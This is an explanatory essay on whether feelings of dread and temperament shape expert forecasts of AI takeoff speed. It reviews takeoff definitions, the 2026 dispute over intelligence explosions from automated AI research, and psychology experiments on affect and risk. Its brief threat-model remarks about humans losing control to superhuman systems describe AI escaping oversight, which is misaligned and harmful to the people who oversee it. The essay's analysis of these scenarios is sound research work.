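# How Affect and Dread Shape Expert Judgments about AI Takeoff Speed

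## Takeoff speed, affect and dread

AI takeoff is the transition from systems of roughly human-level ability to systems far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, and a slow one many years or decades. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every estimate of its speed is a forecast, and researchers' forecasts differ widely. Many of these researchers care a great deal about the outcome, since a fast takeoff could bring medical cures decades early or end with people losing control of the machines. This raises the question of how much of their disagreement comes from evidence and how much from feeling and temperament.

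People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines and with the probability of catastrophe. A timeline is the date by which AI reaches a stated level. One forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2060 and AI that outstrips all human science six months later. Another might expect human-level AI in 2028 and the next step thirty years after that. The first has the longer timeline but the faster takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is also separate from takeoff speed. A fast takeoff is usually thought more dangerous because it leaves governments and engineers less time to find and fix mistakes. But a slow takeoff is also dangerous, because several rival superhuman systems might exist at once, and the safe ones would have to hold out against the unsafe ones. Someone can consistently expect a fast takeoff and a good outcome, so a feeling that raises their estimate of harm need not change their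 estimate of speed.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the wiki of the research project AI Impacts, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what people now call fast takeoff is moderate on this scale.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the equation behind Bostrom's argument for expecting speed. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom expects the effort to grow because human-level AI will attract money and talent, and because at some point (the "crossover") the system will do most of the work of improving itself. If recalcitrance meanwhile holds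 steady or falls, growth takes off. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but he doesn't rule out a slow one.

The guide's author doubts the middle of this argument. Projects often attract more interest without growing large enough to supply most of their own inputs. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice. The argument depends on how strong the loop is, and Bostrom's chapter doesn't give a number for that.

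Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test instead. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be unprecedented, and Christiano thought the whole process might take only a few years. He wanted the test to capture whether weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive.

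The test can classify a takeoff as fast even when the technology improves gradually. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but remains a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Output then leaps with no four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff counts as fast. Forecasters who expect superhuman AI within a few years can also end up predicting a fast takeoff by this test, because earlier systems would have no time to spread through the economy. Two people who both say they expect a slow takeoff may therefore agree on very little, and some apparent disagreement among experts arises only because they measure speed differently.

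### The dispute as it stands in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so the debate has narrowed to how much automating that research would speed up AI progress. People fear, or hope for, an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round comes faster than the last.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that takeoff could be fast, with years of progress compressed into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work there that AI systems completed on their own, with people supervising only in broad outline, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running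 costs, a single leading developer, which now employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Those systems would write better AI software, which would yield a larger and more capable AI workforce to improve the software further, without waiting for new chips. The authors say that a coherent path to this outcome exists and that the evidence so far fits it, but they do not predict that it will happen. They concede that scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could each slow the loop.

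Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a gradual takeoff in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously. But they argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however fast a machine designs it. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers from start to finish, expert reviewers rejected the results. Two of the three had already made a fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

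These two positions overlap more than their reputations suggest. Chan and colleagues mostly discuss how fast capability could grow inside AI companies, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss how fast the world outside would change, so one could accept much of both. They disagree about whether AI can take over the open-ended part of research. If it cannot, the loop in which AI improves AI will always depend on human researchers.

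### A small parameter with large effects

In a simple model, takeoff speed can depend heavily on one uncertain number. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, the stock of computing hardware stays fixed, and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the research done so far. Doubling that effort doubles capability if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

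Each doubling of capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so it does the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which means that doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took six months. The first and last rows use the extremes of the published estimates for r.

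| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 3.1 | about 19,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.21 | 0.62 | 1.3 years |

Moving r from 0.8 to 1.2, a modest-looking change, cuts the time by three quarters. An expert who leans toward 1.2 would predict a takeoff of a few years, while one who leans toward 0.8 would predict a takeoff that lasts more than a decade and slows as it goes.

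The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with measured gains in software efficiency, separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals (ranges that, given the model and data, hold the true value with 90% probability) are very wide. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is wholly above the threshold. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. Their version of the model lets the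 rate of progress rise more than in proportion to the number of researchers, so doubling times shorten faster than in the table.

The same data can support the opposite conclusion. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and in the scenario only the number of researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill try a standard economic assumption that extra labor can partly make up for missing hardware. They give hardware a weight of two thirds because companies spend roughly that share of their research money on it. This cuts the effective value of r by two thirds, and every one of their estimates drops below 1. The predicted explosion therefore disappears because of a choice about the form of the equation, without any new observations.

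Estimates of r could be too high or too low for other reasons. Researchers estimated r over years in which computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains they credited to better software may have come from more computing power, and the true r may be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Paper counts also miss ideas that travel from one field into another. The model comes from the study of whole economies growing at a few percent a year. At r = 1.2, it predicts infinitely many doublings in about 4.6 years, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. No one knows how many doublings of software efficiency would take AI from human level to far beyond it. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change little.

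A more recent calculation concerns the loop as it runs today, with people still in it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. In their model, progress would accelerate without further growth in human labor or hardware if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate is around 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. Both camps can cite this estimate, since it puts the loop below the threshold but getting stronger.

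CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2025 and found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The workshop's report warns that new evidence might not resolve the disagreement, because the participants held different assumptions about how AI research works. An expert still has to settle on a number, or at least a leaning, and evidence this inconclusive leaves room for feelings to influence that judgment. This doesn't show that they do. Ho and Whitfill attribute the disagreement to weak data and flawed models, and calm people could disagree just as much over evidence of this quality.

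### Affect, dread and temperament

Affect is the good or bad feeling a person has toward a thing. It comes quickly, often before any reflection, and can be much fainter than an ordinary emotion, such as a slight warmth at the word "vaccine" or a slight recoil at "reactor". People who judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it are using what psychologists call the affect heuristic, for which there is experimental evidence. How good or bad AI is and how fast it will develop are logically separate questions. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public talk about AI, accordingly treats valence (good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory as separate dimensions, but people may not keep them separate in their own thinking. An expert whose dislike of AI moved their estimate of r from 0.8 to 1.2 would still be well inside two of the three published intervals, and no colleague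 could point to the mistake.

Dread is the feeling attached to hazards that people see as catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Psychologists measure it by asking people to rate many hazards on scales such as how far those exposed can control the danger, whether they chose it, and how many it could kill at once. The ratings tend to be correlated, so researchers can combine them into a single dimension, on which nuclear accidents score high and bicycles low. An intelligence explosion, as its critics describe it, has nearly every feature that raises the score. A few companies would start it, everyone would be exposed, and it might be impossible to stop. A slow takeoff leaves more room for control and so ought to arouse less dread. This difference in dread doesn't show which scenario people will think more likely, because a frightening prospect can either hold their attention or make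 them avoid thinking about it.

Feelings also differ in their source. Integral affect is caused by the thing being judged, as when a forecaster thinks about superhuman AI and is afraid. Incidental affect comes from something unrelated, as when the same forecaster fills in the survey in a gloomy mood after sleeping badly. If incidental affect moves a forecast, that is a mistake, because a bad night's sleep is no evidence about r. The influence of integral affect is less clearly a mistake, because an engineer's unease about a system may carry information from many small observations that the engineer could not list. Incidental affect is also easier to study. Researchers can randomly assign people an unrelated mood and see what changes, but it is much harder to change how a working AI expert feels about AI without also changing what the expert knows about it.

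Temperament is a person's settled disposition to feel and expect good or bad things. Psychologists measure it with personality questionnaires or by looking for pessimism across unrelated hazards. If someone gives unusually high odds to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disaster alike, their forecasts may reflect their temperament more than anything specific to AI. It is not obvious, though, whether a gloomy temperament should make someone expect a faster or slower takeoff. A fast takeoff could bring the worst outcomes people can imagine and also some of the best, so an optimist might expect one as readily as a pessimist. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to transforming society, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics agree. If this observation is right, people with opposite feelings about AI can hold much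 the same view of its power, and a scale from hopeful to fearful will predict forecasts of speed rather badly, though strength of feeling might predict them better.

### Three explanations of a link

If a survey found that the researchers who dread AI most also expect the fastest takeoff, the result would have at least three possible explanations.

Feelings might drive forecasts, and people like to explain their opponents' views this way. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their gradual view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the writer admits to the same wish. This may be right, but the essay doesn't measure anyone's wishes, and a defender of the gradual view could reply that disaster also has an allure. Supporting this explanation would require a case in which the feeling and the forecast change while the evidence stays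 the same.

The forecast might instead drive the feeling. Someone might work through the estimates of r, conclude that AI could outrun human control within three years, and become frightened. Fear is a reasonable response to that conclusion. The same essay calls it terrifying to acknowledge how unlike ordinary technology AI may be, so one of its paragraphs describes both a wish that shapes belief and a belief that produces fear. A questionnaire given once cannot distinguish these two effects, because both produce the same correlation. Questioning the same people before and after news about AI research would help show whether the feeling or the forecast changed first.

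The third possibility is that something else drives both dread and the forecast. Training could do it, if economists learn to expect diminishing returns and also hear fewer stories of machines escaping control. Employment could too, since people who think AI will move fast may seek jobs at the companies building it, where they see internal results that outsiders don't and work with colleagues who are excited or afraid. Social circles could also have this effect. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organization Forethought describes five interviewees found through the interviewers' professional networks, and cautions that their views best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress. People in such a circle can pick up both a forecast and a mood from the same friends, which makes it look as though one caused the other. To test for this,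 a researcher could compare people who share a background but differ in how they feel. If the link between dread and expected speed vanished among them, background would be the better explanation.

The explanations can also be true together. A person might join a worried circle, adopt its forecast, become afraid because of it, and then interpret the next ambiguous result in light of that fear. The forecast might still be correct, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. If r turns out to be 1.2, an expert whose dread moved their estimate toward 1.2 will still have been right.

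## Experiments on feeling and judged probability

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to change people's feelings about hazards without changing their evidence, to see whether their judgments change too. Most of the volunteers have been students or other members of the public, and the hazards have included nuclear power, disease and terrorism. The experiments below measured how risky a hazard seemed, how often people thought it killed, or how probable they thought a bad event was. They bear most directly on forecasts of catastrophe, since none of them measured judgments of takeoff speed.

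### How psychologists extracted dread from ratings

The dread dimension began with a questionnaire reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978), which asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only each item's benefit to society, while others judged only its risk of causing death, giving the least risky item a 10 and rating the rest in proportion, so that a 40 meant four times the risk. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm comes, how well scientists understand the risk, how well the people exposed understand it, how far skill or care can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, whether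 it kills people singly or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

The researchers then looked for scales that rise and fall together. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Hazards that aroused gut dread also tended to be ones that kill many people at once (a correlation of 0.68), are likely to be fatal (0.75) and cannot be controlled (0.70). When scales overlap this much, factor analysis can summarize most of the information from nine scales in two numbers. It takes each hazard's average rating on each scale and computes the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation among hazards. It then computes a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts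 for the most remaining variation. The correlation between a scale and a combination is called a loading, and researchers name each combination after the scales that load heavily on it.

Both studies produced two such combinations, which together accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Psychologists now usually call them unknown risk and dread risk. Nuclear power scored high on dread risk in 2013, with component ratings of 5.97 out of 7 for killing many people at once, 5.28 for gut dread and only 2.19 for controllability. Bicycles scored 2.33, 1.61 and 5.42 on the same scales.

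The characteristics that make up the dread dimension have changed, though. In the 1978 data, the likelihood of death dominated, with a loading of 0.91. Whether people chose the risk hardly mattered (0.03), and control mattered only a little. In the 2013 data, gut dread, lack of control and mass death all had loadings between 0.85 and 0.90 in absolute value, and involuntariness had risen to 0.65. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which made the dimension famous, was published between the two, after other studies had already found that lack of control was part of it. The usual description of a dreaded hazard as catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary therefore fits the 2013 data better than the 1978 data.

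People tend to judge the hazards they dread as riskier, with a correlation of 0.64 in 1978. That figure compares 30 hazards using ratings averaged over all participants, so it reflects differences between hazards and shows little about differences between people. It also doesn't show whether dread itself makes hazards seem riskier. People might think nuclear power is risky because an accident could kill thousands, and dread it for the same reason. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one statistical model, gut dread had no significant link of its own with judged risk. But with so few hazards and such heavily overlapping scales, the model could not reliably separate the feeling from the beliefs that go with it, which requires an experiment.

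### Risk, benefit and the affect heuristic

The best-known experiments start from the finding that the riskier people think a technology is, the fewer benefits they usually think it has. This is odd, because there is little reason for risk and benefit to be opposites. If anything, dangerous technologies ought to be more useful than average, since people tend to abandon those that are both dangerous and useless.

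To explain this inverse link, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) also asked people to rate each technology overall, from good to bad. They found that the link depended on this rating. Someone who disliked pesticides, for instance, would tend to rate them as both dangerous and not very useful, and someone who liked them would do the reverse. This suggested that people derive both judgments from a single feeling.

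The inverse link does not appear in every study. Neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 one found a significant correlation between judged risk and judged benefit across the 30 hazards, probably because in both studies one group rated risks and another rated benefits. Averaging over each group removes most of the differences between people who like a technology and people who don't, which the affect heuristic is supposed to explain.

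Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tried to show that feeling causes the inverse link between judged risk and judged benefit. They reasoned that feelings arise faster than analysis, so people in a hurry should rely on them more. The inverse link did get stronger under time pressure. In another experiment, participants read one-sided information, such as a text describing nuclear power as very risky without mentioning its benefits. If people judge risk and benefit from the same feeling, reading that the risk is high should also lower their estimate of the benefit. Judgments mostly moved this way, and the changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.74.

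*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the one-sided-information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a text about each, and rated them again. Each participant read only one kind of text, which described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. Texts about high risk lowered judged benefit by 1.01 points on average, and texts about low risk raised it by 0.74. Texts about high benefit lowered judged risk by 0.62. Texts about low benefit should have raised judged risk, but it barely changed, falling by 0.14. One of these texts explained that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or for running motors, which gives readers little reason to be upset.

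The replication reports correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 in its two samples, although the shifts themselves were a point or less. Each correlation compares just 12 results, one for each combination of text and technology. The correlations therefore show that the pattern is regular across conditions, but not that a person's feeling about nuclear power almost determines their estimate of its benefits.

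These experiments also didn't measure whether the texts changed people's feelings, or whether those feelings then changed their judgments. Efendic and colleagues point out that participants may simply interpret "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". A reader might also reasonably infer that a very dangerous technology will need expensive safeguards and so will be worth less. There is solid evidence that good or bad news about one quality of a technology changes how people judge another. It is plausible that feelings cause this effect, but these experiments don't establish that.

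A survey about AI had a rather different result. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans using 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or coming to see humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 statements for risk, benefit, overall value and likelihood. Judged risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in how good or bad people found the statements, while expected likelihood had no significant relation to how good or bad they found them. On average, then, people did not expect the AI developments they disliked any more or less than the ones they liked. Averages can hide how individuals judge, as they did with risk and benefit, and whether something will happen in the next decade is closer to a question about timelines than about takeoff speed.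 Even so, people can evidently dislike a prospect without thinking it more probable.

### Mood, fear and anger

Other experiments tested incidental affect, which is feeling caused by something unrelated to the judgment. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) had students read a newspaper-style story about a person's death and then estimate how often various hazards kill. The sad story raised their estimates for all the hazards. A single death is almost no evidence about national death rates, so the increase was a mistake.

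The increase in estimates did not depend on how closely a hazard resembled the one in the story, which suggests that the story did not simply bring similar deaths to mind. A cheerful story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. If the same effect holds for AI forecasters, one in low spirits would give higher odds to catastrophes of every kind, including ones unrelated to computers.

This result suggested that any bad feeling makes the world look more dangerous. Lerner and Keltner disagreed, because fear and anger are both unpleasant but involve different beliefs. A frightened person feels uncertain and powerless, whereas *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) explains that an angry person tends to feel certain and in control. If people carry these beliefs over into their next judgment, fear should make them pessimistic and anger optimistic.

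Lerner and Keltner tested the idea in four studies, reported in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. In others, they compared their own chances of experiencing good and bad life events with other people's. Participants who were fearful by disposition made more pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while those who were angry by disposition made more optimistic estimates and accepted gambles. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. The same contrast between fear and anger appeared when the researchers induced these emotions, which is stronger evidence that emotion was the cause.

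After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and a different group of colleagues were able to test this on people who had strong feelings about the subject and knew a good deal about it. In pilot tests, described in *Security Perception* (2008), they found some news coverage of the attacks that made viewers afraid and some that made them angry. They then ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether people already felt the emotion or the researchers induced it. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. A difference between two groups of forecasters can therefore reflect feeling even when it looks like a difference in background.

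According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, which would mean more than 50 million people nationwide. They put the average American's chance at 48%, so even though they were badly frightened, they thought they were safer than average.

Their alarm was also more selective than the 1983 experiments would suggest. In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, including Lerner, found that judgments of terror risks depended on whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but judgments of routine risks, such as other violent crime, did not. If living nearby had made people more pessimistic in general, they should have judged the routine risks to be greater too. However, people near New York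 may also have had reason to think their area was a more likely target.

The contrast between fear and anger has since become less clear. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans. They measured how fearful, angry and happy participants generally were, and asked them to compare their chances of various life events with other people's. Overall, more fearful people were more pessimistic, and angrier people were more optimistic once the researchers controlled for fear and happiness.

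That last condition is important because, without it, anger went with slightly less optimism (a correlation of −0.15). Angry people are often fearful too (the two traits correlated at 0.54), and the optimism that anger is supposed to produce appears only after a statistical adjustment for fear. Angry people in everyday life may therefore be no more optimistic than anyone else.

The results also depended on the type of event. For bad events, fear and anger were both associated with pessimism, with or without the adjustment, as the older view of mood would predict. For ambiguous events, whose outcome is less certain and less clearly under anyone's control, the adjusted results again showed opposite associations for anger and fear. An AI catastrophe is both bad and ambiguous, so it is unclear which result applies to a researcher who is furious with AI companies. Lu and colleagues did not repeat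 the study in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions, so their results concern disposition. Whether a passing burst of anger lowers estimates remains less certain. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled the recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

### When the probability stops mattering

Feeling can distort a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, roughly what one would expect. A second group, asked about a painful but harmless electric shock, would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The researchers had told this group the probabilities, but people gave them very little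 weight.

The explanation is that the thought of a shock produces an image and an unpleasant feeling, and the feeling depends far more on the image than on the odds. Dread rises sharply when the chance goes from zero to small, but hardly grows after that. A person who feels this way about AI may want the same policies whether the probability of catastrophe is 2% or 40%. This suggests that people who dread an outcome may have little use for a precise estimate of its probability, and so may not work very hard to get one, but it doesn't predict any particular error in their estimates.

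### Wishes, stakes and the cost of a mistake

In the experiments described so far, unpleasant feelings mostly made bad outcomes seem more likely. Wishful thinking has the opposite effect. If people believe what they want to believe, someone who dreads an AI catastrophe should give it a lower probability than the evidence warrants. The suggestion that people expect a gradual takeoff because they would like one relies on the same mechanism.

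Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and found less support for wishful thinking than its reputation suggests. The clearest results came from a card game in which players know how many cards in a small deck are marked and predict whether the next card drawn will be one of them. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would cost them money. But when researchers asked people for a probability, wanting an outcome had little reliable effect. Perhaps people who must say yes or no, with no good reason to choose either, guess hopefully without believing that the odds have changed. If so, wishes would matter more for an expert who must answer "fast" or "slow" than for one who can answer "40%".

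Some apparent wishful thinking may come from arousal rather than desire. Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, proposed that having a stake in an outcome makes people physically aroused, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. A football fan's racing pulse, for example, would raise the fan's estimate of the chance of a win. If so, stakes should also raise the judged chance of bad outcomes, and Vosgerau reported experiments in which they did. On this account, the judged chance depends on how strong the feeling is, not on whether it is positive or negative. People thrilled by superhuman AI and people terrified of it would both overestimate its chances, which would fit the agreement that Kapoor and colleagues observed between industry leaders and their critics.

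*Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether people judge an event more likely just because it would be worse. Participants saw the objective chance of an event in visual form, so they didn't have to rely on memory or news coverage. When people could do something about the event, participants gave it a higher probability if its consequences were terrible than if they were mild. The researchers favored the explanation that participants were allowing for the consequences of a wrong estimate, though dread distorting perception could also explain the result. Underestimating a deadly and preventable danger may lead to deaths, while overestimating it usually leads only to needless precautions.

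Treating underestimation as worse than overestimation can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally plausible. If guessing too high is as bad as guessing too low, the best single answer is 10%. Now suppose each percentage point of underestimation is k times as bad as a point of overestimation. The best answer is then the number that has a k/(k + 1) chance of being at least as high as the true value. With k = 9, that chance is 90% and the answer rises to 18%. The forecaster's beliefs have not changed, and strong feeling need not be involved. Two researchers with identical views about AI could therefore publish very different probabilities because one was giving a best guess and the other a warning.

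### Reading about AI catastrophe

In 2025 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of such scenarios but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants considerably more throughout.

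Hoes and Gilardi were testing the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against such distraction in individuals, but notes that catastrophe stories could still affect where institutions direct funding and regulation. The result also shows that a small amount of reading can change how people feel about an AI catastrophe. Because the outcome measured was concern, it doesn't show whether reading changes how probable people think a catastrophe is or how fast they expect takeoff to be.

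The headlines could also inform participants. Someone who had never heard that some scientists fear extinction from AI would have learned it from them, and could reasonably have become more worried. In that respect the headlines resemble the one-sided texts about nuclear power more than the newspaper story about a stranger's death. An AI researcher who has read hundreds of such headlines would probably learn nothing from one more. Finding out whether expertise protects people from the other effects requires studying experts.

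The table sets out the direction in which each mechanism would move the judgments of someone who dreads AI.

| Mechanism | Judged chance of an AI catastrophe | Judged chance of great benefits from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | Up | Down |
| General low mood | Up, along with unrelated hazards | Down |
| Fear | Up | Down |
| Anger, where it accompanies the dread | Down in the original studies, up for bad events in the replication | Up |
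| Insensitivity to probability | No change, but the number has less influence on decisions | No change |
| Wishful thinking | Down | Up |
| Misread arousal | Up | Up |
| Allowing for the cost of underestimating | Up, if people can still prevent it | No change |

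## Experiments on threat and judged speed

Takeoff speed is a matter of timing, and a person can be certain that something bad is coming but still misjudge when it will arrive. Psychologists have studied fear and timing mostly with spiders, snakes and stage fright, at distances of a few meters or over periods from seconds to months.

### Feared things that seem to arrive early

When an object heads straight for an observer at a steady speed, its image in the eye grows faster and faster, a pattern known as looming. Dividing the image's current size by its rate of growth gives the arrival time, with no other information needed. An image that spans two degrees and is growing by half a degree a second will arrive in about four seconds, whether the object is small and near or large and far away. Whether the object is a snake or a butterfly should also make no difference.

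Vagnoni, Lourenco and Longo (2012), in *Threat modulates perception of looming visual stimuli*, found that people expect a threatening animal to reach them sooner than a harmless one. Participants watched a photograph of a snake, spider, butterfly or rabbit expand on a screen for one second before it disappeared. They imagined the animal still approaching and pressed a button when they thought it would have hit them. The true arrival times ranged from three to five seconds, and the images expanded at the same rates for every animal, but people pressed earlier for snakes and spiders. Participants were all told to imagine a collision, so the difference was in when they expected it to happen, not how likely they thought it was.

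Participants who were more afraid of snakes and spiders tended to expect them to arrive earlier, with a correlation of −0.37 after controlling for responses to the harmless animals. This modest correlation leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. In a further experiment, scrambled versions of the pictures had no such effect, so colors and brightness were not responsible. In another, participants saw an animal for one second before a plain blue disc approached, and the disc did not seem to arrive any sooner after a snake than after a rabbit.

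The blue disc result differs from Johnson and Tversky's finding that a sad story raised estimates for every hazard. In the blue disc experiment, feelings about the thing being judged (integral affect) changed the judgment, but feelings from an unrelated source (incidental affect) did not. If AI forecasts worked the same way, a researcher's fear of AI could shorten their estimates, but a bad mood from poor sleep would not.

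Others have found the same effect, including Brendel and colleagues (cited in *Action ability modulates time-to-collision judgments*). But Li, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli*, point out that threatening pictures are also more arousing than harmless ones, and that findings in this area have been inconsistent. The blue disc experiment makes it unlikely that arousal left over from an earlier picture causes the effect, but the approaching picture itself could still arouse people. If arousal is the cause, excitement should shorten estimates as much as fear does, which would fit Vosgerau's proposal about stakes.

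Someone who presses the button early might see the snake as moving faster or as closer. Cole, Balcetis and Dunning studied judged distance in *Affective Signals of Threat Increase Perceived Proximity* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *My, What Big Teeth You Have! Threatening Objects Appear Closer*, they first had 101 students stand 156 inches (about four meters) from a live tarantula. Students who felt more threatened judged the tarantula to be closer, and those who felt more disgusted judged it to be farther away.

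In the second study, 48 women each met a male student who was working with the researchers. Each woman then watched one of three videos, in which he talked about guns and his pent-up aggression, about urinating in customers' drinks, or about his classes. Afterward, she returned to the room and estimated the distance to him, which was 132 inches. The estimates averaged 55.0 inches after the aggressive video, 73.9 after the neutral one and 78.4 after the disgusting one. All three averages were far too low, and the average after the aggressive video was about a quarter lower than after the neutral one.

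The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only about 16 women per video. But the abstract of *Affective Signals of Threat Increase Perceived Proximity* reports that the difference between threat and disgust remained after the researchers controlled for physical arousal and the strength of the negative feeling. This is evidence that arousal isn't the whole explanation, at least for distance. It also suggests that an expert can find AI companies repellent without feeling that the danger is near.

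PsyPost's *Spider fear inflates size perception* describes a study comparing spider experts with people who are very afraid of spiders. The study found that fear can distort judgments of size and that expertise may help keep them accurate. But the experts were presumably not very afraid of spiders, so it is hard to tell whether their knowledge or their calm made the difference. This makes the result hard to apply to AI researchers, many of whom have both expertise and fear.

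### Anxiety as a sense of accelerating danger

Most psychological theories of anxiety hold that anxious people overestimate how likely a bad event is and how much harm it would do. The psychologist John Riskind thought these theories left out movement. He argued that a moderate danger that is growing by the minute causes more anxiety than a large but stable one. In this theory, anxious people imagine threats as approaching and rapidly getting worse, and some people do this habitually, even when the threat is standing still.

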